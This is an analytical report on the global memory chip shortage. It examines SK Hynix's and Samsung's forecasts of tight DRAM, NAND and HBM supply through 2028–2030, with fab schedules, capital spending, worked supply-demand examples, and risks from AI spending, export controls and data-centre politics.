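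In June SK Hynix announced a far larger plan to spend 1,100 trillion won at three Korean sites over the coming decades, and warned that even faster construction would not satisfy AI demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). It now aims to complete all four Yongin fabs by 2033 instead of 2045 (杨, 2026, *SK海力士投资54万亿韩元建设两家新工厂*). Most of that capacity would arrive too late to affect a shortage that ends in 2030.

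### Building early, equipping later

Kim said SK Hynix would build the shells of the Yongin fabs and M17 ahead of schedule but open their clean rooms in phases, adjusting equipment deliveries and production increases to demand. If demand falls short, the company will have paid for an empty building, which costs far less than a fully equipped fab, and it will not have added to a glut.

Because of this policy, slow construction is a weaker argument for a shortage in 2029 and 2030 than in 2027. A company with an empty shell only has to fit out the clean room, install machines and raise production, which may take a little over a year if M15X is typical and the machines arrive on time. SK Hynix could therefore wait until 2028 or early 2029 to decide how much of its available space to use in 2030. By then it will know much more about demand, and its decision will partly determine how tight the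 market is in 2030.

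## Samsung's case for continued tightness in 2028

Samsung expects memory to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026, and it doubts that producers can make enough extra chips in 2028 to catch up with demand, however much they spend before then. Its executives explained the supply side of this forecast in detail but said much less about demand in 2028, so the demand side depends on how many orders are still unfilled at the end of 2027.

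### Demand in 2027

According to 권, Samsung said on the October call that it expected unprecedented memory demand in 2027 because of the race to build AI infrastructure and the spread of personal AI agents.

Samsung forecast that spending on AI infrastructure would reach a historic level in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Baburajan's *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (2026), drawing on the results, reports that Samsung also expected AI-related demand to outgrow the industry's supply by a wider margin than in 2026. On the earnings call, memory sales chief Kim Jaejune said he expected the investment to come from hyperscalers and from leading AI developers building their own data centres, according to 黄's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026).

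These developers are fairly new direct customers. *Samsung earnings call*, a post on the investor's blog Markos, reported that they had approached Samsung because they could no longer get enough capacity through cloud companies. They may add less to demand than they request, because a developer with its own data centre may rent less from a hyperscaler. Until the hyperscaler cuts its own order, Samsung receives two requests for memory to do the same work.

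The argument about personal agents applies most clearly to NAND. Kim said that cloud services running such agents had brought many additional requests for QLC drives, which fit more data in the same space by storing four bits in each memory cell. Kim had also linked agents to server demand in July, according to 董's *三星电话会* (2026). As agents spread, AI models process far more text, which increases the load on both ordinary servers and AI servers, and both need DRAM.

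박, 김 and 박 (2026), in *[컨콜] 삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판..10개사와 메모리 LTA 협상"(종합)*, reported that Samsung expects some phone and PC demand to weaken in 2027. Kim said the company would adjust its mix of DRAM and NAND products as demand changed. It can therefore supply more server memory in 2027 without a new fab by making less for phones and PCs. Samsung did not estimate how much capacity this would free up. Since it still forecasts a wider gap between supply and demand, it must expect AI demand to grow by more than phone and PC demand falls.

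The strongest evidence for 2027 is in HBM. According to 권, Samsung has agreed prices at its target level for all the HBM it can supply that year, and its main customers keep asking for more. But HBM makers usually sell out well in advance, as Micron did for 2026, so selling out isn't by itself a sign of an unusual shortage. The requests for more are better evidence, although Samsung didn't say how much more, and some buyers may be asking several suppliers for the same chips.

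Prices are more direct evidence of demand. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270% above its 2025 average, according to its quarterly report, as summarised in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026). Even at these higher prices, customers asked for more memory than they got.

### Orders carried over from year to year

All of this evidence concerns 2027. In July, Kim said that orders producers cannot fill in one year carry over into the next. Kim was explaining why 2027 would be tighter than 2026, but the same reasoning applies to 2028.

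Carried-over orders can prolong a shortage even after supply has caught up with new demand, as this example with invented numbers shows.

| Year | New orders | Carried over | Total wanted | Supply | Left unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 2027 | 140 | 20 | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| 2028 | 150 | 40 | 190 | 150 | 40 |

In Samsung's forecast, producers in 2028 make exactly as much memory as customers newly order, but customers receive less than 80% of what they want because earlier orders remain unfilled. Supply would have to exceed new orders for a while to clear that backlog.

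How much of the backlog carries over depends on the customer. A cloud company that could not equip a data centre in 2026 probably still wants to equip it in 2027. A phone maker that launched a model with less memory will not buy the rest later, and a buyer that ordered twice what it needed will cancel the surplus as soon as deliveries improve. If every unfilled order in the example lapsed at the end of the year, the market would be in balance in 2028. Samsung did not say what share of its unfilled orders it expected to carry over. Adding unfilled orders to the next year's demand may also count some demand twice, because a customer's request for 2027 may already include what it failed to get in 2026.

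### When 2027 spending turns into chips

Samsung expects memory makers to use their 2026 profits to increase capital spending sharply in 2027. It doubts that the extra spending will add much to the number of bits they make in 2028, because a new fab takes more than three years to make its first wafers, according to Kim's July figure.

Money spent in 2027 can reach the market at very different times, depending on what it buys:

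- A fab begun in January 2027 would make its first wafers in 2030 at the earliest, if it takes more than three years.
- A fab begun in the middle of 2026, and paid for partly in 2027, could start production in the second half of 2029.
- Machines installed in 2027 in a clean room that is already finished could be making chips in 2028.

Samsung's forecast therefore covers only 2028. The lead-time argument suggests some relief in 2029, because spending that comes too late for 2028 should begin to produce chips that year and many more in 2030. Whether those chips would be enough depends on demand in those years, which Samsung did not forecast.

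Samsung's argument for 2028 is strong for new buildings and weaker for machines. Samsung said that the *increase* in 2027 spending would struggle to contribute to supply in 2028, so the rest of the 2027 budget could still contribute a lot. Samsung is right if most of the increase goes on buildings, but if producers use much of it to equip clean rooms that are nearly ready, some of the resulting memory will reach customers in 2028. Samsung gave no industry-wide breakdown of spending on buildings and machines.

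The argument also omits producers' 2026 spending. Samsung's own budget grew by 60% that year, and that spending has an extra year to increase chip output.

### Larger chips and more metal layers

Samsung's other supply argument is that the chips in HBM4E and HBM5, the next two generations of HBM, will be larger than those of the previous generation and have many more metal layers (the wiring that connects the parts of a chip). Fewer large chips fit on a wafer. Each extra metal layer adds production steps, so the same machines finish fewer wafers in a month. Samsung expects both changes to raise the conversion ratio between HBM and conventional DRAM.

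If each chip takes up 10% more area and each wafer needs 10% more machine time, the same equipment makes about 17% fewer chips. A ratio of 3 then rises to about 3.6, provided each chip holds as much data as before and conventional DRAM doesn't change.

Producers have contracts to deliver a certain amount of HBM, so a higher ratio means they must use more wafers for it. A producer that used 20 of its 100 wafers for HBM at a ratio of 3 needs 24 to deliver the same amount at 3.6. That leaves 76 wafers for conventional DRAM instead of 80, a loss of 5%. DRAM shipments grow by 20% to 25% a year, so a loss of this size slows growth but doesn't stop it. The effect is larger if customers also want more HBM each year, as Samsung expects.

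But larger chips raise the ratio only if their data capacity doesn't grow as much as their area. SK Hynix managers said that each HBM4E chip would store more than an HBM4 chip. If it stored a third more in the example above, the equipment would make about 10% more HBM bits, and the ratio would fall to 2.7. The reported remarks contain no figures for chip area, data per chip or the ratio, so outsiders cannot calculate the net effect. Micron has also said that the ratio rises with each generation, which supports Samsung on the direction of the change, though Micron, like Samsung, benefits when people expect supply to be scarce.

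HBM4E's timing fits 2028 well. Samsung plans to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and increase it in the second half, so HBM4E should make up much of its HBM output in 2028. Samsung did not give a production date for HBM5, and that generation's potential effect on 2028 supply is less clear.

### Samsung's capital spending

Samsung plans to spend 84.4 trillion won (about $63 billion) on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from 52.7 trillion in 2025, according to *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元，但净利仍低于预期* (鲍, 2026). The chip division will get 76.8 trillion of it, 29.3 trillion more than in 2025.

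Besides memory, the chip budget pays for Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, which will make processors and other chips for outside customers. The amount that could ease the memory shortage is therefore less than 76.8 trillion won, but Samsung did not say how much of the budget goes to Taylor.

Two-thirds of Samsung's 2026 spending falls in the second half of the year. The company spent 56.9 trillion won in the first nine months, including 29 trillion in the third quarter, and its forecast leaves 27.5 trillion for the fourth. Kyal (2026), writing for the research service Visible Alpha, put second-quarter spending at 14.1 trillion won, 31.5% below what analysts had expected. (Samsung's October figures imply 16.8 trillion for that quarter, presumably because the two sources count spending differently.) Either way, Samsung spent much less in the second quarter than in the third, and money spent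 in the autumn of 2026 has less time to add to output in 2028 than money spent earlier.

Samsung's slow start is not explained by a shortage of cash. The chip division's operating profit in the third quarter was 106.5 trillion won, more than its capital spending for the whole year. 박, 김 and 박 reported that Samsung also plans to return between 90 trillion and 110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than it will invest in all its factories. These figures are consistent with Samsung's claim that supply is limited more by time than by money. They would also be consistent with deliberate restraint, and Daniel Oh, Samsung's head of investor relations, described the policy as matching investment to customer demand.

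### The Pyeongtaek and Yongin fabs

Samsung's next memory fabs are in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, and in Yongin, where SK Hynix is also building. In Pyeongtaek, Samsung is building a fifth factory, P5, as two separate fabs.

| Fab | Progress in 2026 | Next date reported | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5-1 | Frame going up in July; orders for supporting equipment by December | Main machines arrive May–June 2027, two months earlier than first planned | More than 10 trillion won for machines |
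| P5-2 | Site work from June | Production in 2029 | About 60 trillion won |
| Yongin, first fab | Samsung moves the opening forward | Operation in 2029, one to two years earlier than planned | Not reported |

Most of these dates come from industry reporters, and Samsung has not confirmed all of them. In *삼성전자, P5 첫 양산라인 구축 속도…장비 도입 내년 2분기로 앞당겨*, 장 (2026) reported in September that Samsung was discussing the earlier delivery date with its main equipment suppliers. The Yongin date comes from industry sources cited in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026). The evidence for P5-2 is the weakest, since its date and cost come from a machine-written news brief, DoNews' *三星提前半年启动平泽P5 Fab 2晶圆厂建设* (2026). DoNews also put P5-2's planned output at 200,000 to 300,000 wafers a month.

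P5-1 is the only one of the three that could add much memory in 2028, and its suppliers' contracts suggest that the schedule is realistic. Suppliers won orders for clean-room products in July, pipes in September and electrical work in October, according to *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* (박, 2026). In December the equipment maker STI announced a 96.5 billion won contract, probably for the system that feeds chemicals to the production machines, which cannot run without it. The contract ends on 5 April 2027, a month or two before the main machines are due.

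The dates for ordering the main machines are less consistent. In July, 권 (2026) reported in *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* that the orders were imminent and that Samsung was also preparing to equip a second P5 production line. Five months later, 박 expected most of the orders to start in April or May 2027 at the earliest. A machine ordered in May is unlikely to arrive in June, so either Samsung has reserved the machines in advance or the delivery date will slip.

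If the machines do arrive by June 2027, and P5-1's first line takes about 13 months to equip and bring to full production, as SK Hynix's M15X is expected to, the line would reach full output in the summer of 2028 and add to supply for part of that year. This is the clearest exception to Samsung's claim that spending in 2027 will add little to supply in 2028, because Samsung will be buying machines in 2027 for a building that is nearly ready.

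P5-2 and Yongin will not start production until 2029 or later. Site work on P5-2 began in June 2026, and Samsung says a new fab takes more than three years, which would put the first wafers in the second half of 2029 and full production after that. Samsung hopes to save time by copying the design of P5-1, which shortens planning and review. Samsung C&T, the group's construction company, has also handed office buildings and other ordinary work to outside builders so it can concentrate on fabs.

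### HBM or conventional DRAM

Samsung has not published how many of its DRAM wafers are used for HBM, but its market shares give a rough idea. In July it aimed to raise its share of the HBM market to match its share of the whole DRAM market by the end of the year, and in October it said it had probably already done so. 박, 김 and 박 estimated that share at around 40%. If a company has the same share of both markets, HBM makes up the same fraction of its DRAM revenue as of the industry's. SK Hynix depends on HBM far more, because its share of the HBM market is much larger than its share of the whole DRAM market.

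Samsung is therefore less exposed than SK Hynix to the rising conversion ratio, and it has more conventional lines on which to raise output. But it has been moving towards HBM. It had only 33% of the HBM market in the second quarter, and its HBM growth since then has used wafers that could have made about three times as many conventional bits. Samsung cannot easily reverse the move in 2027, because customers have already bought all the HBM it plans to make that year.

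### Could Samsung add supply sooner than SK Hynix?

Samsung is larger than SK Hynix and is spending 84.4 trillion won in 2026, about twice the 40 trillion or more that SK Hynix plans to spend. However, Samsung's total includes spending on displays and on chips for outside customers. If Samsung also had empty clean rooms, it might be able to end the shortage earlier than SK Hynix expects.

Samsung's existing factories have little spare capacity. In its quarterly report, Samsung put the utilisation of its memory lines at 100% from January to September 2026, meaning that the machines ran whenever they were available. This figure does not count clean-room space without machines, but such space seems scarce too. Samsung told analysts that customers with existing contracts had asked for larger volumes more often than it expected, and that it had little extra supply to offer them.

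Recent shipment figures are mixed evidence for continued tightness. In July Samsung expected its NAND shipments to grow by a high single-digit percentage in the third quarter, Kyal reported, but they grew by mid-single digits at most. For the fourth quarter, however, Samsung forecast shipment growth of 15% to 20% in DRAM and about 15% in NAND, so it can still increase output quickly at times. SK Hynix forecast DRAM growth of about 25% for the same quarter.

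SK Hynix's new fabs are slightly ahead of Samsung's for 2028. SK Hynix began ordering the main production machines for Y1, its first Yongin fab, in October 2026, and 박 expected them to start arriving in the first quarter of 2027. Samsung's machines for P5-1 are due in the second quarter. Samsung could take the lead from late 2029, because it hopes to begin production at both P5-2 and Yongin that year, while SK Hynix will not open the first clean room of its next DRAM fab, Y2, until June 2029.

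Samsung also intends to control how fast it uses the new space. It told analysts in October that it would build clean rooms in advance and install machines according to market demand. SK Hynix has the same policy. In Markos's account of the July call, Samsung gave capacity first to customers who accepted binding commitments, and installed machines in line with signed demand. Neither company would say how fast its wafer capacity would grow. Whether Samsung's forecast for 2028 proves right therefore depends partly on how many machines it chooses in 2027 to put into P5-1.

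Samsung would be unlikely to end a large shortage alone, even if it expanded quickly. It has about 38% of the world's DRAM revenue. If it makes a similar share of the bits, and customers want 20% more DRAM than the industry makes, Samsung would have to raise its output by more than half to close the gap by itself, plus whatever it needed to keep up with growing demand.

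## Supply and demand after 2028

SK Hynix and Samsung both expect memory to be scarce in 2028, so when the shortage ends depends on supply and demand in 2029 and 2030. By then, several fabs that producers began building in 2026 and 2027 should be making chips.

### How growth rates decide the year

All the figures in this example are assumed. In 2026 producers supply 100 units of memory and customers want 110. Supply then grows by 25% a year and demand by 27%, so in 2028 customers want 1.14 times what producers can deliver. From 2029 new fabs raise supply growth to 35% a year, and demand grows by either 15% or 30% a year.

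| Year | Supply | Demand, growing 15% from 2029 | Demand ÷ supply | Demand, growing 30% from 2029 | Demand ÷ supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 110 | 1.10 | 110 | 1.10 |
| 2027 | 125 | 140 | 1.12 | 140 | 1.12 |
| 2028 | 156 | 177 | 1.14 | 177 | 1.14 |
| 2029 | 211 | 204 | 0.97 | 231 | 1.09 |
| 2030 | 285 | 235 | 0.82 | 300 | 1.05 |

If demand grows by 15%, the shortage ends in 2029. If it grows by 30%, the shortage lasts through 2030, although the gap narrows. Samsung's statement about 2028 fits both cases, because the two cases are identical until the end of that year. SK Hynix's 2030 forecast fits only the 30% case.

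The example assumes that customers cancel unfilled orders at the end of each year. If they carried all of them over, producers would enter 2029 with a backlog of 46 units, and the shortage would last into 2030 even with demand growing by 15%.

The result depends just as much on the 35% assumed for supply. The table uses the same starting position in 2028 and gives the demand growth below which the shortage would end.

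| Yearly supply growth, 2029–2030 | Shortage ends in 2029 if demand grows by less than | Shortage ends by 2030 if demand grows by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 7% | 14% |
| 30% | 14% | 22% |
| 35% | 19% | 27% |

Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron expects the industry's DRAM bit shipments to grow by a low-20s percentage in both 2027 and 2028. If supply growth stayed at 22%, demand growth would have to fall to about half the assumed 27% for the shortage to end by 2030.

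Raising output by 35% a year would take a lot of new clean-room space. If finer processes and better yields add 12% a year to the bits on each wafer, producers would need 9% more wafers a year to raise output by 22%, but 21% more to raise it by 35%.

### New fabs and their dates

Micron has published the fullest schedule among the other memory makers.

| Producer and site | Product | Next date |
|---|---|---|
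| Micron, Tongluo (Taiwan) | DRAM | Volume shipments by mid-2027 |
| Micron, first Idaho fab | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Hiroshima (Japan) | DRAM, including HBM | First output in second half of 2028 |
| Micron, Singapore | NAND | First output in second half of 2028 |
| Micron, second Idaho fab | DRAM | First wafers in late 2028 |
| Micron, first New York fab | DRAM | First wafers in 2030 |
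| CXMT, Shanghai, Hefei and Beijing | DRAM | In planning, with no opening dates announced |
| SK Hynix, Yongin and Cheongju | DRAM and NAND | First clean rooms: Y1 February 2027, M17 December 2028, Y2 June 2029 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek and Yongin | Memory | P5-1 machines May–June 2027; P5-2 and Yongin production 2029 |

Seven of these projects are due to open or start production between July 2028 and the end of 2029. This suggests that supply growth will speed up after 2028, but a new fab makes few chips at first. If these fabs take about as long to fill as SK Hynix's M15X, much of their output will arrive in 2030. Growth of 35% is therefore more plausible for 2030 than for 2029. If supply in the example grew by 25% in 2029 and 35% in 2030, the shortage would last through 2029 even if demand grew by only 15%.

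The fabs due in 2027 matter less for when the shortage will end, because those plans were already public when both Korean companies forecast tight supply in 2028. Micron's Tongluo site is running about a quarter ahead of plan, according to notes on Micron's June call by Dolphin Research, a broker's research team. Micron is also building a second clean room there.

Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and CXMT together take about 96% of the industry's DRAM revenue, and the other producers are too small to change the outlook much. If Taiwan's Nanya and the rest also account for about 4% of output, doubling their production would add only about 4% to world supply.

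Kioxia and SanDisk, which share fabs in Japan, and China's YMTC make NAND, so their expansion mainly affects the NAND shortage. Micron's Singapore fab and SK Hynix's M17 will also add NAND from around the end of 2028. The DRAM and NAND shortages could therefore end in different years, and a forecast for "memory" as a whole could be right for DRAM and wrong for NAND.

### What could delay new supply

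Micron's budget suggests buildings are still the main constraint. It plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which began in September 2026, and more in the second half. Most of the increase will go toward building fabs rather than buying machines, 鲍 reported. This supports Samsung's argument that extra spending in 2027 will add little output in 2028, at least in Micron's case. It also means Micron is preparing space for 2029 and later.

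The schedule for Micron's Hiroshima fab leaves little room for delay. Machines should start arriving in the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026), but Micron's October schedule has output beginning in the same six months. Japanese media also gave 2028 as the target for shipping products, according to 권's *마이크론, 日 히로시마에 14조 투자…차세대 D램·HBM 생산기지 구축* (2026). These dates can all hold only if the first machines arrive early in those six months and work almost immediately. Even then, the fab would add very little supply before 2029.

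Japanese subsidies make Micron less likely to abandon the project and more willing to build before it knows what demand will be in 2029, though they do not speed up construction. The government will provide up to 536 billion yen for equipment and research, compared with Micron's investment of 1.5 trillion yen.

Chipmaking machines could become the next bottleneck. Producers plan to equip many of the new fabs at about the same time, and they buy from the same few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print tiny patterns on wafers in the finest DRAM processes. Micron has signed a multiyear supply agreement with ASML, according to Dolphin Research. That protects Micron, but if ASML can't raise its output enough, another producer will have to wait longer.

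A delay at one company would not by itself decide when the shortage ends. If a fab due to add 3% to world supply in 2029 opened a year late, supply growth in the example would fall from 35% to about 31% that year. If demand grew by 15%, it would be 99.7% of supply, so the shortage would still end in 2029, but only just. Two such delays would push the end into 2030.

### China's CXMT

CXMT could change world supply more than any other producer outside the three largest. Its three fabs, two in Hefei and one in Beijing, can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. It plans new plants in Shanghai and Hefei and is considering another in Beijing. These and other sites under discussion could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month, according to Reuters reporting summarised in China Money Network's *CXMT Plans Second Memory-Chip Plant in Beijing Amid Expansion Drive* (2026). In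 August the company was still discussing how to pay for the new Beijing plant, so that plant is unlikely to contribute much before 2029.

CXMT also aims for 30% of the DRAM market by 2030, up from about 9%, according to Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*. Doubling its wafers would not be enough to reach that share. If its share of bits is also 9% and every other producer raises output by 20% a year from 2026 to 2030, CXMT would have to make nine times as many bits in 2030 as in 2026. With twice as many wafers, it would need four and a half times as many bits on each.

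If CXMT expanded more modestly, doubling its wafer output by 2030 and getting 12% more bits from each wafer every year, its share would reach about 13%. World supply would be nearly 5% larger than if CXMT had grown at the same rate as its rivals. In the example with demand growing by 30%, customers want 5% more than producers can deliver in 2030, so the extra output would almost close the gap. This assumes that the 35% supply growth in the example does not already include that output.

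Export controls make CXMT's plans harder to carry out. US, Dutch and Japanese rules restrict which chipmaking machines Chinese companies can buy, and Shilov named access to advanced tools as the bottleneck for CXMT. A producer without EUV machines can print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, but each pass adds time and another chance of a fault. Controls can therefore reduce the bits CXMT gets from a fab even if the fab opens on time. Looser controls would increase that output. Neither SK Hynix nor Samsung is reported to have said what it assumes about export controls.

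Besides adding factory space, CXMT announced in September that it would invest 35 billion yuan in wafer testing and research, according to Yicai Global's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities*. The research company DIGITIMES sees CXMT's stock-market listing as a shift from adding capacity towards mainstream products and better processes, according to Lin (2026), in *CXMT reaches 7.67% DRAM share with US$4.4B IPO, 2028 tech roadmap*. Better processes may do more to ease the shortage than added capacity, if export controls allow them.

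CXMT can ease the shortage even if its chips don't reach American data centres. If a Chinese phone maker buys conventional DRAM from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung can sell its chips to someone else or move some wafers to HBM. Moving wafers helps less, because HBM uses more capacity per bit.

### Demand forecasts to 2030

Few independent forecasts cover demand after 2028. The most useful is from Omdia, which expects combined demand for DRAM and NAND to grow 19% a year through 2030. SK Hynix cited this forecast when it approved its new fabs.

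If demand grew by 27% in both 2027 and 2028, as in the example, a four-year average of 19% would mean growth of only 11% or 12% a year in 2029 and 2030. The shortage would then end in 2029 if supply grew by 30% a year, and in 2030 if supply grew by 22%. On these assumptions, a forecast that SK Hynix used to justify new fabs implies that the shortage will end earlier than SK Hynix itself predicts.

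This result warrants caution because Omdia's figure includes NAND, and demand for DRAM alone may grow faster. The forecast may also count what customers will receive rather than what they want to buy.

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, attributes continued tightness to demand growing faster than supply. He must therefore expect underlying DRAM demand to grow faster than the low-20s percentage rate that Micron forecasts for shipments, at least through 2028. Micron also expects HBM demand to grow faster than conventional DRAM demand until then, 鲍 reported. Faster growth in HBM demand would make the shortage harder to end.

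Self-driving cars could add demand by the end of the decade. Mehrotra said that a car that can drive itself unsupervised in at least some areas usually carries more than 200 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as current driver-assistance systems. A million such cars would need at least 200 million gigabytes, about as much as 130,000 CPU sockets in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. No reported Micron forecast covers sales of these cars, so their effect on the 2030 market is still a guess.

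### The Bank of Korea's spending scenario

In a written reply to a member of parliament in October 2026, South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, estimated what would happen if US technology companies slowed their AI spending in 2027. Korean chip exports would be $50 billion to $100 billion lower than the bank had previously forecast, according to 冯 (2026), in *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报*. The scenario also assumes that chip prices fall by 10%, and it would lower South Korea's economic growth in 2027 by about 0.4 percentage points.

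The fall is measured against the bank's earlier forecast, so exports could still be higher than in 2026. South Korea exported $56.4 billion of semiconductors in October, nearly 260% more than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). Twelve months at that rate would total about $677 billion. If the bank's 2027 forecast were close to that, a 10% price cut would remove $68 billion, and export volumes about 5% below forecast would account for the rest of a $100 billion fall.

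A 10% price cut would be a mild downturn for the memory industry. After such a cut, Samsung's average memory price for the first nine months of 2026 would still be 233% above its 2025 average, instead of 270%. A collapse in AI spending could do far more damage, because both prices and volumes have fallen sharply in past gluts.

The bank did not present the scenario as its main forecast. In July it had rejected claims that the chip cycle had peaked and expected the boom to continue for some time, according to The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026). In October it warned that AI demand and the memory cycle were very uncertain.

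A cut in 2027 would also threaten the 2028 forecasts, on which the two Korean companies agree. In the worked example, supply catches up in 2027 if demand grows by less than 14% that year instead of 27%. The fabs now under construction could still open in 2028 and 2029, adding chips to a market that would already have enough.

### How firm hyperscaler budgets are

SK Hynix expects a wider range of buyers to offset a slowdown at any one of them. Later research by the Bank of Korea casts doubt on this. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) reports that South Korea's chip exports seem to be going to more countries but increasingly depend on AI investment by US technology giants. Taiwan, for example, links Korean chipmakers to US companies. A memory maker could therefore add customers in several countries without reducing its dependence on spending by a few US companies.

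Some of those budgets depend on borrowing. Nicole Gorton-Caratelli of Bloomberg Economics estimated that Amazon and four other large companies would commit more than $1.6 trillion to AI investment between 2023 and 2027. Part of the money comes from debt and share sales, some of them in private markets that disclose little, and Gorton-Caratelli warned that returns might be late and lower than expected. If lenders become less willing to lend, a company may have to cut its orders even if its customers still want more computing power.

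Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, modelled a slump in technology investment and share prices. In 2028, US output would be 2% below its baseline and the euro area's 1.4% below, and Asian exports would fall too. The firm added that this kind of damage could begin without a collapse in AI investment, since worries about financing could raise borrowing costs first. Its published results don't include a figure for memory demand, but a slump in 2028 would reach memory makers just as many of their new fabs were about to open.

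Long-term contracts would only partly protect memory makers. Micron's 26 multi-year agreements require customers to pay for agreed volumes even if they don't take them. Micron expects these agreements to provide more than 35% of its revenue through 2030, but its other sales have no such protection. Customers' financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, total $32 billion, about a fifth of the roughly $150 billion in contracted sales that 鲍 reported. Micron can keep selling to these customers in a downturn, but it could not easily force a customer in serious trouble to pay the rest.

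South Korea publishes export estimates for the first 20 days of each month, which 冯 described as a way to spot a cut in AI spending before it appears elsewhere. Chip exports in the first 20 days of October were $27.5 billion, 222.5% more than a year earlier. Because these figures are in dollars, rising prices can hide weaker volumes for a while.

### Power, permits and construction

Hyperscalers cannot use memory in unfinished data centres, however much money they have. The Democratic victory in the US midterm elections in November 2026 added a political risk to the existing shortages of power and construction capacity. *Korea's chip-driven growth faces risks from potential US data center curbs* (Lee, 2026) reports that investors feared the party would restrict new data centres, although it had announced no specific measures by 8 November.

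Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for conditions on taxes, electricity rates, water use and construction labour for newly approved data centres. Projects already approved could go ahead. Such rules would have little effect on memory demand in 2027 but could reduce it in 2029 or 2030, when data centres approved under them would be buying equipment. Kim Dae-jong, a business professor at Sejong University, told Lee that much would depend on whether politicians stopped construction or allowed it under stricter requirements.

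A delay in demand can end a shortage temporarily. In the earlier example, demand grows by 30% a year after 2028. If construction problems moved a tenth of 2029's demand into 2030, demand in 2029 would fall to 0.98 times supply, and customers could get all the memory they wanted. In 2030 demand would rise to 1.13 times supply, and the shortage would return. A single year of easier supply would therefore be weak evidence that SK Hynix was wrong about 2030.

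### Software that needs less memory

AI developers can also reduce the memory each task needs. One way is to store a model's parameters less precisely. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, 100 gigabytes at one byte and 50 gigabytes at half a byte. Lower precision can make answers worse, so developers have to find out how far they can lower it for each model. They can also compress the temporary data a model keeps while it processes a long text.

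Modest but steady savings in memory use would be enough to end the shortage sooner. If AI use would otherwise raise memory demand by 30% a year, software that cut the memory needed per task by 11.5% a year would reduce demand growth to 15%. In the worked example, the shortage would then end in 2029 instead of lasting through 2030.

High prices give hyperscalers a good reason to look for software that uses less memory, especially if memory takes up 68% of their capital spending in 2027, as TrendForce forecasts. But cheaper AI attracts more use. A cloud company that halves the memory per task can serve twice as many tasks on the same machines, or run a larger model, and may not buy less memory. Total demand falls only if use grows too little to offset the saving.

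### Phone and PC makers priced out of the market

If phone and PC makers that cut back on memory because of its price buy more when prices fall, they could prolong the shortage and make any later glut less severe. For instance, a phone maker that cut its models from 12 gigabytes to 8 could go back to 12. But not all of the lost sales will return, because many people who kept an old phone in 2026 will buy only one replacement later.

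If data centres take 60% of 2026's memory, the middle of the range CSIS cited, other buyers get 40 of the 100 units in the worked example. If prices led those buyers to put off buying another 10 units until 2029, demand that year in the 15% case would rise from 204 to 214 units. That would exceed the supply of 211, so the shortage would last a little longer.

In the same example, supply exceeds demand by 50 units in 2030. That is more than phones, PCs and everything else outside data centres received in 2026, so returning buyers could not absorb it all. Producers would probably see the surplus coming and leave some clean rooms empty, as SK Hynix and Samsung have said they would do if demand were weak. Supply would then grow by less than 35%, which would reduce the surplus. But the machines already installed would keep making chips, and prices would have to fall until those chips sold.

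## What each company gains from its forecast

SK Hynix and Samsung both benefit when customers and investors expect memory to stay scarce, because customers then accept longer contracts on terms that favor the seller and investors pay more for the seller's shares. This shared incentive is a reason to treat both forecasts with care, but it does not explain why SK Hynix spoke about 2030 and Samsung only about 2028.

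### The supply contracts

SK Hynix told analysts in October 2026 that it had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, including large cloud companies (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer. *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung had signed long-term agreements with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more, with some of those talks nearly finished. Samsung's customers for these contracts now include phone and car makers as well as AI companies.

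| | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Customers signed | 14 | 10 |
| Customers in talks | Number not given | 10 |
| Usual length | Five years, with some extensions under discussion | Five years, extended a year at a time |
| Price | Follows the market within an agreed range | Minimum price for general-purpose memory; other terms vary |
| Money paid in advance | Deposits | Prepayments |
| Share of capacity | Over 50% of 2027 and 2028, signed | 60% to 70% of 2030, a target |

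Samsung's target refers to its capacity in 2030, which was unclear when the company first gave the percentage. *삼성전자 "글로벌 5대 고객과 LTA…메모리 60~70% 장기계약"* (권, 2026) reported that in July Samsung expected 60% to 70% of its DRAM and NAND capacity to be under contract once it had finished talks with five AI customers, but gave no year for that capacity. TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026) referred to "future capacity". The year matters because Samsung is building fabs. If its capacity grew by half between 2026 and 2030, contracts for 65% of the 2026 capacity would cover only 43% of the 2030 capacity.

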